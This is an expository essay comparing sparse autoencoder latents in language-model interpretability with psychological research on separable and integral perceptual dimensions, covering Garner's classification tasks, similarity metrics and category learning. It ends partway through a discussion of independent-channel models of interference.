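# Do sparse dictionary features match the dimensions people treat as separate?

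## Sparse dictionaries and the claim made for their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a combination of a few units from a very large set, called the dictionary. A person or another language model then gives each unit a short label, such as "text in French" or "words of praise". A list of labelled units is much easier for a person to read than several thousand raw numbers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal workings produce its outputs.

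Reading the list as an inventory of what the model represents also assumes that each unit stands for one property and that the property varies on its own. Psychologists distinguish between separable and integral dimensions of perception. Colour and shape are separable because a person can attend to one and ignore the other, while brightness and saturation are integral because people perceive them as one whole. It is an open question how often the units of a sparse dictionary match separable dimensions.

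### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of *n* numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Reading this vector one neuron (one number) at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

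A property may instead correspond to a direction in the space, which will usually run across many neurons at once. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, adding the direction to the activations shifts the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection of the activations onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Call any property that varies across inputs a factor. If every factor at a layer has a direction, the activation vector *h* is approximately a weighted sum:

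h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first factor and f₁ is that factor's value on the current input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version, that this is true of only some concepts. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off the activations, and adding a single direction often changes a model's behaviour as intended. But some known representations need several dimensions or nonlinear operations, which is evidence against the strong version. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

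A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more factors than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up part of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three factors in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one factor is present at strength *t*, the reading along its own direction is *t* and the reading along each of the others is −*t*/2, so setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can tell this input from one where all three are absent.

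Recovery therefore depends on the assumption that most factors are absent from most inputs. That assumption fits a factor like "mentions a dog" better than one like sentence length, which has some value in every input.

Superposition also remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise even when factors do not outnumber neurons. For example, if two factors lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both factors even though the directions do not overlap.

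### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use an SAE to try to recover both the directions and the values in the weighted sum from the activations alone. The idea comes from older work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units.

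The computation has two steps. An encoder, with a matrix *E* and a bias *b*, turns the activation vector *h* into a longer vector *z*. A decoder, with a matrix *D* and a bias *c*, turns *z* back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary, on the input. The matching column of *D* is the latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The width of the dictionary is its number of latents, normally many times *n*. The nonlinearity σ leaves most entries of *z* at zero. Two measures of sparsity are L0, the number of latents active on an input, and L1, the sum of the sizes of their activations.

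Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a very large number of activation vectors so as to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity term)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using latents, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Neither part refers to meaning or to how people divide up the world. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a specified structure as a separate goal, which an SAE may not have reached even if its loss is low.

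The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. The earliest used an L1 penalty together with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An L0 penalty would be closer to the aim, but L0 changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training can't use it. With an L1 penalty, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making all its activations smaller and its decoder directions longer. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. The penalty still pulls activations below the values that would reconstruct best, which is called shrinkage.

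JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. Researchers can then penalise L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no useful gradient of its own. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest values on each input, which caps L0 at *k*. A variant, BatchTopK, caps the average L0 over a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

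In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about one million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. In the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google suggests one of the two middle widths and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. Width and L0 are both settings, and width does not measure how many things a model represents. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) announced more than 30 million learned features in the earlier *Gemma Scope*, but added that many of them probably overlap.

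### A small reconstruction

Suppose an activation vector is h = (3, 0.5), and a dictionary of width three has unit-length decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero.

The encoder takes the dot product of *h* with each direction, which gives 3, 0.5 and −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −1.4. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so *z* = (3, 0.5, 0), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 0.5), which reconstructs *h* exactly. A JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1, or TopK with *k* = 1, would keep only the first latent, giving a reconstruction of (3, 0), a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1.

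The researcher's choice of λ determines which version is better. With a penalty on L0 and λ = 0.1, the two-latent version has a loss of 0.2 and the one-latent version has a loss of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the two-latent version is better. At λ = 0.3 the losses are 0.6 and 0.55, so the one-latent version is better, even though the model's activation is the same.

In the same example, replacing the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty causes shrinkage. If only the first latent is active, with activation *a*, the loss is (3 − a)² + 0.25 + λa, which is lowest at a = 3 − λ/2. For λ = 0.3, that is 2.85, although 3 would reconstruct the vector better.

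### Latents, factors and labels

The arithmetic doesn't settle what the first latent stands for, and the field's vocabulary has tended to obscure this. Earlier papers used "feature" both for the units an SAE learns and for the properties the model is supposed to represent. Lieberum and colleagues instead called the learned units latents, but "feature" still has several uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can mean an element of a dictionary or a node in a circuit. The paper contrasts both with causal representation learning, which assumes that true underlying factors exist and studies when they can be recovered from data. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

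A latent is a part of the SAE that has a direction and an activation on each input. A factor such as topic or colour is a property of the inputs and varies whether or not any latent tracks it. A label is a short description someone has given a latent, and it can be wrong.

Language models now write most labels, because there are millions of latents, too many to read through by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that first runs the SAE over a sample of ten million tokens. For each latent, a language model then sees 40 short passages on which the latent was active, with the active tokens and their strengths marked, and writes a description. A language model then uses only that description to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that do not, and its success gives the description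 a score. Labels written from the strongest examples alone tend to be concise and specific but miss the rest of the latent's activity, while examples drawn evenly from all strengths can produce labels too broad to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quartile of activation. It also adds a harder test, in which the passages that do not activate the latent do activate another latent with a similar decoder direction.

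### The claim under test

The claim is that a latent tracks one factor that a person could consider alone. *Tracks* means that the latent's activation follows the factor across all inputs, including those where the activation is weak or zero. *One* means that the activation stays the same when only other factors change. *That a person could consider alone* means that people can judge the factor while ignoring the others, as they can judge shape while ignoring colour.

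A much weaker claim is that a latent's strongest examples look coherent. Suppose the twenty passages that activate a latent most strongly all describe red circles. The labels "red", "circle" and "red circle" all fit these passages. Choosing among the labels requires passages about red squares and blue circles, which the strongest examples don't include. The weaker claim is true whichever label is right, but the stronger claim is probably false if the right label is "red circle", because colour and shape are two factors that people can treat separately.

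Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a feature's label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate if the label predicts activation on new positive and negative cases, and stronger if the label also holds up against hard negatives and counterexamples. Even good scores warrant caution, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

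In early work, Bricken and colleagues had the stronger claim in mind but did not quite test for it. They wanted to break the activation space into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own". They considered a decomposition good if one can describe when each unit is active, if its effects on later layers agree with the description, and if the units together account for much of what the layer does. A "red circle" latent, which combines color and shape, could meet all three criteria. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

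The first of three answers to the question is that latents do recover independent factors. Theory supports this where activations are sparse sums of directions that overlap little, because dictionary learning can then recover those directions, up to their order and scale. Researchers should then find much the same latents when they change the width, the penalty or the random starting point. But Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, and that several different sparse combinations can then produce the same activation.

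According to the second answer, latents reflect the training objective. A loss that penalises each active latent may favour one latent for "red circle" over separate latents for "red" and "circle". Wider dictionaries may replace a broad latent with several narrow ones (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one already represents its content (feature absorption). If this answer is right, changing the researcher's settings should change the latents even when the model stays the same.

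The third answer is that many concepts have no independent axes to recover. Shi and colleagues describe work in which a model's representations of days and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though researchers disagree about whether the circle is the basic unit there. An SAE applied to such a shape will still return latents and a reconstruction, but a better penalty would not turn those latents into independent factors. A model may also organise its concepts in ways people have no words for.

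Different answers may well be right for different concepts in the same model. The second and third are easy to confuse because in both cases the latents fail to match factors that people would name separately. Telling them apart requires independent knowledge of which dimensions people can separate, which psychologists have measured directly.

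## Separable and integral dimensions in human perception

The difference between separable and integral dimensions first appeared in judgements of similarity. In 1950 the psychologist Fred Attneave had people compare parallelograms that differed in size, tilt and colour, and squares that differed in area and in how much light they reflected. When two figures differed in two ways, the sum of the two differences predicted how different people judged them to be much better than straight-line distance did. In 1958 Warren Torgerson reported that straight-line distance was the better predictor for colour chips that differed in brightness (how light or dark a colour is) and saturation (how far it is from grey). Burns's 2014 thesis, *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, quotes Torgerson's suggestion that the sum might work where the dimensions are "obvious and compelling" and straight-line distance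 elsewhere.

Roger Shepard developed the suggestion in 1964, partly from the way people describe differences. When asked how two shapes differ, people nearly always name the dimensions the experimenter varied, such as size and tilt. But they name only a single difference between two colours that vary in hue and saturation, and the word they use changes from pair to pair, such as "warmer", "deeper" or "pinker". Shepard called the first kind of dimension analysable and the second unitary. Gregory Lockhead introduced the word "integral" for unitary dimensions in 1966, and Wendell Garner later settled on "separable" for analysable ones.

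### City-block and Euclidean distance

Both rules treat stimuli as points in a space where greater distance means less similarity. Researchers build such a space by multidimensional scaling, a procedure that looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match people's similarity ratings. If two stimuli differ by Δx on one dimension and Δy on another, the two distances are

city-block: d = |Δx| + |Δy|

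Euclidean: d = √(Δx² + Δy²)

City-block distance is the length of a walk between two points along a grid of streets, and Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. Both are Minkowski metrics, d = (|Δx|ʳ + |Δy|ʳ)^(1/r), with *r* = 1 for city-block distance and *r* = 2 for Euclidean distance. Values in between are also possible, and Shepard expected real dimensions to fall along a continuum.

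Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another. The city-block distance between them is 3 + 4 = 7, and the Euclidean distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. An experimenter can estimate the 3 and the 4 from pairs that differ on only one dimension, then check whether people judge the pair that differs on both to be about 7 or about 5 apart.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees while leaving the stimuli in place changes the differences to (3 + 4)/√2 ≈ 4.95 and (4 − 3)/√2 ≈ 0.71. The Euclidean distance is still √(4.95² + 0.71²) = 5, but the city-block distance is now 4.95 + 0.71 ≈ 5.66. If people's judgements follow the city-block rule, the choice of axes matters, and we can infer from the judgements which axes people are using. If the judgements follow the Euclidean rule, every rotation fits equally well. Jones and Goldstone (2013), in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, point out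 that a Euclidean fit mainly shows that the space has no particular orientation.

By this test, only separable stimuli have privileged axes. Colour scientists use scales of brightness and saturation, but a pair of diagonal scales, one of which might run from dark and dull to light and vivid, would fit similarity judgements just as well. So a dictionary latent that mixed size with tilt would miss axes that these judgements reveal, but one that tracked the diagonal colour scale would not. The L1 penalty on a sparse autoencoder is a city-block sum, so it also depends on the choice of axes.

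Which rule applies can depend on how the physical properties are displayed. Hyman and Well (1968), in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, used red patches that varied in brightness and saturation. Some cards had a single patch that varied in both, while others had two patches side by side, one varying only in brightness and the other only in saturation. Eight people slid each card towards a standard card, moving it closer the more similar it looked. Hyman and Well then computed a score that would be 0 for perfectly Euclidean judgements and 4 for perfectly city-block ones. The median was 0.9 for the single patches and 4.0 for the split ones. It was also close to 4 for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a drawn radius.

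One participant had noticed that each geometric dimension had only four values and was counting steps, which would produce city-block judgements whatever the circles looked like. Hyman and Well therefore ran a second experiment with fewer sessions, in which most participants never saw more than three cards at once. For the twelve of these participants whose data they kept, the medians were 0.4 for single patches and 2.7 for split ones. The difference remained but was smaller, and the judgements were noisier. Noise seems to push judgements towards the Euclidean pattern, so a Euclidean fit is less reliable than a city-block fit.

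Even for separable dimensions, a single map of similarities can fail. Burns repeats Amos Tversky's example that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica was not similar to Russia. If dissimilarity were a true distance, Jamaica and Russia could not both be close to Cuba and far from each other. People can switch from one separable dimension to another between comparisons, and Shepard suggested drawing a separate map for each state of attention.

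### Generalization from one stimulus to others

Similarity also governs how far people extend what they have learned. Someone who falls ill after eating one mushroom will avoid others that look like it, and this tendency declines roughly exponentially with psychological distance. When stimuli vary on two dimensions, a line through all those that produce the same strength of response forms a diamond with its corners on the axes if the dimensions are separable, and is close to a circle if they are integral (Soto, Quintana and colleagues, 2015, *Why are some dimensions integral?*).

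These shapes follow from the two distance measures. The points at a city-block distance of 5 from the origin, such as (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), form a diamond. The points at a Euclidean distance of 5, such as (5, 0) and about (3.54, 3.54), form a circle. With separable dimensions, learning therefore spreads further along an axis than diagonally.

Shepard explained both shapes as the result of reasonable guesses about the world. A learner assumes that a stimulus and others with the same consequence fill a region of the space, but does not know the region's size or position. The chance that a second stimulus shares the consequence is the proportion of possible regions containing the first stimulus that also contain the second. If the possible regions are rectangles aligned with the axes, and their lengths and widths are independent, the calculation produces diamonds.

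Either of two assumptions produces rounder contours. Shepard assumed that the regions are squares, because a class that extends further on one integral dimension tends to extend further on the other. The alternative is that regions can be long and thin and point in any direction. To distinguish between these assumptions, Soto and colleagues ran two experiments on causal learning. In the first, separable dimensions produced an analogue of summation, in which people expect two causes together to have a larger effect than either alone. Integral dimensions produced the reverse. Only the assumption that regions can point in any direction predicted the results of both experiments. On this account, dimensions are integral when the useful categories built from them need not line up with any particular axes.

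### Garner's speeded classification tasks

In 1967 Hyman and Well criticised earlier work as circular. Researchers called dimensions analysable because the city-block rule fitted, then explained the fit by saying the dimensions were analysable. In 1970 Garner and Gary Felfoldy tried to avoid this circularity by defining integrality through several different kinds of measurement, which they called converging operations. Besides similarity, they drew on Lockhead's work on redundant information and Howard Egeth's finding that how much an irrelevant dimension distracts people depends heavily on the stimuli. They tested both effects with one procedure, in which people sort stimuli into two categories as quickly as they can.

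The procedure needs four stimuli, made by combining two values on each of two dimensions. These could be colour chips: dark dull, dark vivid, light dull and light vivid. In the first three tasks below, the person sorts the chips by brightness.

| Task | Chips in the block | Correct sorting | Time if integral | Time if separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Dark dull, light dull | Dark / light | Standard for comparison | Standard for comparison |
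| Correlated | Dark dull, light vivid | Dark / light | Faster than baseline | Same as baseline |
| Filtering | All four | Dark / light | Slower than baseline | Same as baseline |
| Condensation | All four | Dark dull and light vivid / dark vivid and light dull | Slow, but closer to filtering | Much slower than filtering |

In the baseline task, saturation stays constant within each block, and the person does a second block with the two vivid chips. Response time measures how hard it is to tell the two brightness levels apart.

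In the correlated task, saturation changes together with brightness, so people can sort the chips correctly by either one. Someone who takes in the whole colour sees two chips that differ more than the baseline pair and should sort them faster, an improvement called the redundancy gain. Someone who attends only to brightness gets no benefit.

In the filtering task, saturation varies independently of brightness, so it doesn't help people judge brightness. Garner interference is the extra time they take compared with baseline. This measurement is the most directly relevant to the claim about latents, because it shows whether a person can judge one factor while ignoring another. The experimenter then repeats everything with saturation as the relevant dimension, since one dimension may interfere with the other without the reverse being true.

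Condensation uses the same four chips but requires both dimensions. A person can't classify a dark chip without also knowing whether it is dull or vivid. Selective attention can't help here, so separable dimensions lose the advantage they have in filtering. In the second experiment by Soto and colleagues, people solved a learning problem with this structure faster with integral dimensions than with separable ones.

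Garner and Felfoldy had people sort decks of cards with four sets of stimuli, each with two dimensions at two levels. When brightness and saturation varied on a single chip, people sorted faster in the correlated task than at baseline and slower in the filtering task, whichever dimension they were sorting by. When the same two properties varied on two separate chips, sorting times did not differ significantly between the three tasks. Hyman and Well had found the same change in similarity judgements. The size of a circle and the angle of a diameter also behaved as separable dimensions.

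A much larger replication, *Sequential Effects in the Garner Tasks* (Lin and Little, 2017), tested 100 students on red squares that varied in brightness and saturation, and 99 others on rectangles that varied in saturation and in the position of a small line. For the squares, responses were faster in the correlated task and slower in filtering. For the rectangles, the estimated differences were around zero. Individuals differed in the size of the effects but not in their direction. Because of a programming error, everyone in the first group sorted by brightness, so that experiment does not show whether varying brightness also interferes with sorting by saturation. Saturation was integral with brightness but separable from line position, so whether a dimension is separable depends on which other dimension it is paired with.

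### What the reaction times leave open

Filtering adds irrelevant variation, but it also uses four stimuli where baseline uses two, so people see the same stimulus twice in a row less often, and they tend to respond quickly to repeated stimuli. Lin and Little separated the two influences by looking at trials where the irrelevant dimension had the same value as on the previous trial. Even on those trials, people sorted the squares more slowly than at baseline, and this slowing from having more stimuli made up more of the interference than the changes in saturation did. The rectangles had the same increase in the number of stimuli but showed neither effect. Extra stimuli alone therefore do not produce interference, although the size of the interference is a poor measure of how strongly one dimension affects the other.

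Lockhead had a more basic objection to the idea of converging tests. In the example above, suppose the baseline chips differ by 3 in brightness and the correlated chips also differ by 4 in saturation. The correlated chips are then 5 apart by Euclidean distance, so people should find them easier to tell apart simply because they are less alike. Lockhead and King (1977), in *Classifying integral stimuli*, found that distance between stimuli predicted sorting speed in the baseline and correlated tasks, while redundancy did not. If so, the redundancy gain and the Euclidean fit are partly the same evidence counted twice. But distance alone cannot explain the results for separable dimensions. Under the city-block rule the correlated pair would be 7 apart, yet people sort it no faster than the baseline pair. They must be ignoring the second dimension, which leaves a distance of 3.

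People may be able to combine two dimensions even when they show no redundancy gain. In Flowers (1974), *The effect of simultaneous and sequential presentation of stimulus dimensions*, four students identified which of 15 levels they were seeing from a patch that varied in hue, a grey patch that varied in brightness, or both. With two seconds per patch, they were right 57% of the time from hue alone, 58% from brightness alone and 69% from a hue patch followed by the matching brightness patch. Showing the same brightness patch twice gave 64%, so repetition accounts for part of the improvement. With a tenth of a second per patch, the second dimension helped no more than a repeat. People can combine separable dimensions if they have time, and for a similar reason, a redundancy gain is weak evidence against separability under general recognition theory, a later statistical model of perception.

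Garner added new categories in 1976 to account for two other patterns of reaction times. The first came from pairs of parentheses, each facing left or right. People judging one parenthesis were slower when the other varied independently, but no faster when the two varied together. One of the four arrangements, "()", forms a closed figure, and people were quicker to tell it from the others, whether one parenthesis differed or both. They seem to have responded to closure, a property of the pair that neither parenthesis has. Garner called such dimensions configural. A dictionary latent for closure would respond to a combination of the two parentheses' directions, but it would still match what people notice first.

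The other new pattern was one-way interference. In spoken syllables, people could judge pitch while ignoring the consonant, but variation in pitch slowed their judgements of the consonant. A sound can have a pitch without a consonant, but the consonants in these syllables always came with a pitch. Garner had suggested that integral dimensions must always occur together, as hue, brightness and saturation do. Occurring together is not enough to make dimensions integral, since every parallelogram has a size and a tilt, and people separate those easily.

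The same tasks work with more complicated material than coloured chips. Burns describes experiments by Rama Amishav and Ruth Kimchi with faces that varied in their features (eyes, nose and mouth) and in the spacing of those features. Each disturbed judgements of the other in upright faces, but spacing did not disturb judgements of the features in upside-down faces. People could also judge the eyes while ignoring the mouth in both orientations. Amishav and Kimchi did not run the correlated task, so the interference in upright faces could be configural rather than integral. Burns notes that most researchers use only the speeded tasks and leave out Garner's other measurements. Algom and Fitousi (2016), in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the accepted definition of the distinction but criticise studies that depart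 from the original intent.

### Free classification and category learning

Integral and separable dimensions also produce different results in tasks without time pressure. One such task is free classification, which measures how people group stimuli when they can group them however they like. In 1972, Stephen Handel and Shiro Imai designed sets of three stimuli for this task. The first and second stimuli differ slightly on both dimensions. The first and third have the same value on one dimension but differ greatly on the other. People who group the first two are going by overall similarity, while people who group the first and third are going by the stimuli's shared value. People mostly grouped by similarity when the stimuli varied in brightness and saturation, and by a shared value when they varied in size and lightness.

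People also have lasting personal preferences among separable dimensions. When Imai and Garner had people group pairs of dots that varied in position, distance and orientation, about half consistently grouped by distance and half by orientation, even though the differences were equally easy to see. With integral dimensions, people tend to group by whichever difference is larger. People may therefore agree on which separable dimensions are available but disagree on which to use, which is a reason for caution in using one person's grouping as the standard for a latent.

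*Accessing Similarity And Dimensional Relations* (1979) shows that the preference is a matter of degree. In two experiments, 56 undergraduates discovered rules about dimensions more easily with separable stimuli and rules about similarity more easily with integral ones, but they generally leaned towards dimensional rules. People do look for dimensions in integral stimuli, but have more trouble finding them.

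The consequences for learning are clearest in six category problems that Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised in 1961. Each problem divides eight stimuli, which have two values on each of three dimensions, into two categories of four. With colour, shape and size as the dimensions, the problems include these:

- **Type I** depends on one dimension. For example, all squares go in one category and all triangles in the other.
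- **Type II** depends on two. Black squares and white triangles go in one category, white squares and black triangles in the other, and size is irrelevant.
- **Type IV** depends on all three. One category contains a particular stimulus and the three that differ from it in a single respect.

Types III and V also need all three dimensions and amount to a rule with exceptions, while Type VI practically requires people to memorise every stimulus. With separable dimensions, people learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same rate, and Type VI most slowly.

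Overall similarity cannot explain why Type II came second. In Type II, the stimuli most similar to a large black square are a small black square, a large white square and a large black triangle, and two of these three are in the other category. In Type IV, each category forms a cluster of similar stimuli, so similarity predicts category membership better. Type II becomes easier only if people learn to ignore size, which leaves them with four distinct stimuli to sort instead of eight. If people cannot selectively attend to integral dimensions, they should lose this advantage when the dimensions are integral.

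Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested the prediction with colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. They randomly assigned 288 students to the six problems, 48 to each. From fewest errors to most, the order was now Type I, IV, III, V, II and VI. Type II produced significantly more errors than Types III and IV, but its difference from Type V was not statistically significant. Type II was harder than Type IV whichever of the three dimensions was irrelevant, so one hard-to-see dimension is unlikely to have caused the result.

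Nosofsky and Palmeri also fitted ALCOVE, a model that stores every example it encounters and classifies new stimuli by their similarity to those examples. ALCOVE can learn to weight some dimensions more than others, at a rate the researchers estimate from the data. For these colours, the best estimate of that rate was zero. Without this learning, the model still accounted for 94.2% of the variation in error rates and reproduced the order of difficulty exactly.

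Type I was still the easiest problem, even though the model learned nothing about which dimension mattered. Success at sorting by brightness therefore does not prove that a learner has isolated brightness, because similarity between whole colours may be enough. Nosofsky and Palmeri acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with separable dimensions. It runs across experiments, and people learned all six problems more slowly with the colours, so differences in how easily people could tell the stimuli apart might have contributed to the reversal.

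### Pitch and loudness

Most of the evidence for integral dimensions comes from colour, so agreement among the tests might reflect a peculiarity of colour. Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988), in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, ran the tests on sounds that varied in pitch and loudness. They first scaled the sounds so that changing the loudness would not alter the pitch people heard, and changing the pitch would not alter the loudness. Otherwise, apparent interference could have come from a mismatch between the physical and perceived scales.

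Three further experiments also indicated that pitch and loudness are integral, so the pair meets all of Garner's main criteria. In speeded sorting, people were faster when pitch and loudness varied together and slower when the irrelevant one varied independently. Without time pressure, they sorted mostly by overall similarity. Their similarity judgements fitted Euclidean distance better than city-block distance.

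The Euclidean result implies that any other pair of axes should work as well as pitch and loudness. Grau and Kemler Nelson tested this by rotating the axes so that people had to sort by mixtures of the two. Interference in filtering was, if anything, greater across six other orientations. It was also greater when the sounds varied in volume and brightness, two other qualities that listeners can use to describe sounds. Pitch and loudness therefore seem to be privileged axes even though they are integral. The rule that only separable stimuli have such axes holds for similarity judgements but not for every task.

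Jones and Goldstone mention one way to reconcile the findings, which Kemler Nelson proposed in 1993. People may first perceive the sound as a whole and then analyse it into pitch and loudness. If so, a latent that followed pitch alone would match a dimension that is real to listeners, even though loudness interferes somewhat when they attend to it.

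## Whether separability is fixed, learned or a matter of choosing the right axes

Grau and Kemler Nelson rotated the axes of their sounds partly to answer a sceptical account of integrality. In *A Psychophysical Approach to Dimensional Separability* (1984), Patricia Cheng and Robert Pachella argued that dimensions can look integral only because the experimenter has varied physical quantities that don't correspond to the dimensions people perceive. If this were true of all integral dimensions, even colours would have separable axes that researchers hadn't found yet, and one could test whether a latent tracks them.

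### Mismatched axes

Cheng and Pachella worked with triangles. Suppose an experimenter makes four isosceles triangles by combining two shapes, equilateral and right-angled, with two heights, 10 and 12. Suppose also that people judge a triangle's size by the length of its equal sides, not its height. Those sides are 11.5 and 13.9 for the equilateral triangles, and 14.1 and 17.0 for the right-angled ones.

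In a baseline block with only one shape, the taller triangle always has the longer sides, so sorting by height is easy. In the filtering block, the short right-angled triangle has longer sides than the tall equilateral one. People can no longer use side length to pick out the tall triangles, so they slow down, and the experimenter concludes that shape and height are integral. An experimenter who varied side length instead of height would have found no interference.

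According to Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, interference shows that dimensions are integral only if the experimenter also shows that they are the ones people use. Grau and Kemler Nelson came close to meeting both conditions with pitch and loudness, and concluded that integrality is not a "myth". Their rotations covered only straight axes, so a curved pair of scales might do better, although their initial scaling of the sounds makes this less likely.

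Burns recounts that in 1978 Linda Smith and Deborah Kemler rotated the colour axes of brightness and saturation by 45 degrees and found no change in filtering performance, as one would expect if colours had no privileged axes. Later experiments found an advantage for the unrotated axes. In 1993 Robert Melara, Lawrence Marks and Bonnie Potts tested every pairing of hue, saturation and brightness at three rotations, and people consistently did best with the standard axes. A latent that followed a diagonal colour scale could therefore fit similarity judgements without matching the axes on which people sort fastest.

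Melara and colleagues concluded that people perceive colours along these axes from the start, not first as an undivided whole, as Kemler Nelson had proposed. Interference then needs another explanation, and one possibility is that a higher value on one dimension makes the other seem higher too. If vivid chips look slightly lighter than dull ones, a dark vivid chip and a light dull chip will both look closer to the border between dark and light, where decisions are slow. But the same shift moves the dark dull chip and the light vivid chip away from the border, so some responses in the filtering task should be unusually fast. In 1997 Nosofsky and Palmeri looked for these fast responses using sounds that varied in pitch and loudness, and found that even the quickest responses were slower than at baseline.

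### Degrees of separability

Shepard's expectation that dimensions would fall along a continuum has held up fairly well. In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, Bimler, Izmailov and Paramei (2013) asked five students to rate the dissimilarity of 870 pairs of bars, which came in five colours and six orientations. They estimated each colour difference from bars at the same angle and each orientation difference from bars of the same colour. They then looked for the Minkowski exponent (1 for city-block distance, 2 for Euclidean) that best predicted the ratings for bars that differed in both.

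The best exponent for the averaged ratings was about 1.3, but for the five individuals it was 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8 and 3.1, so the average describes only one of them well. If two bars differ by 3 in colour and 4 in orientation, the combined difference is about 9.4 with an exponent of 0.7, 6.0 with 1.3 and 4.5 with 3.1. With 3.1, the colour difference adds only about 0.5 to the orientation difference. Some of the variation between people is probably noise, since the student with the exponent of 3.1 was also the least consistent when the same pair appeared twice.

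The exponent also measures only one kind of independence. In a map of the ratings, colour and orientation occupied separate sets of dimensions, and a given change of angle looked about equally large whatever the colour of the bars. People can therefore perceive two factors independently without combining differences along them by the city-block rule.

Even when dimensions are all regarded as separable, how easily people learn a category can depend on which of them are relevant. *REFRESH* (Sanborn, Heller and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with Shepard's Type II and Type IV category problems, using shape, size and colour. Type II was reliably easier than Type IV only when shape was the irrelevant dimension, although every pair of these dimensions is separable and Type II should therefore have been easier whichever one was irrelevant. In another experiment, people quickly learned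 to sort by a single dimension but had no advantage on Type II, so being able to attend to one dimension does not guarantee that a person can attend to two and ignore a third.

Asymmetric interference can depend on the values the experimenter chooses. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that itself names a colour, and the word usually interferes with naming the ink more than the ink interferes with reading the word. Burns reports that Melara and Jeffrey Mounts could change the direction of the interference by making either the colours or the words easier to tell apart. A more noticeable dimension tends to interfere with a less noticeable one, so experimenters who find one-way interference need to check that the values on both dimensions were equally easy to tell apart.

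### Interference without interaction

A more general problem, according to Burns, is that many models in which two dimensions are independent also predict the results that Garner took as signs of integrality. Burns calls dimensions independent when each has its own processing channel and no information passes between the channels.

The redundancy gain is the easier effect to explain this way. Suppose each channel independently takes either 400 or 600 milliseconds, with equal probability, so it averages 500. In the correlated task, either channel can supply the right answer, and the person responds when the first one finishes. The response takes 600 milliseconds only if both channels are slow, which happens a quarter of the time. The average falls to 450 milliseconds, even though neither channel speeds up the other.

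Garner interference can arise if the two channels draw on limited attention. Each works more slowly when both are active, even though neither changes the other's output. Interference may also arise because people use a shortcut at baseline that fails in filtering. The baseline task has only two stimuli, so a person can repeat the last response when the stimulus stays the same and switch when it changes. Filtering uses four, so the stimulus can change while the correct response stays the same, and the person has to classify each one.

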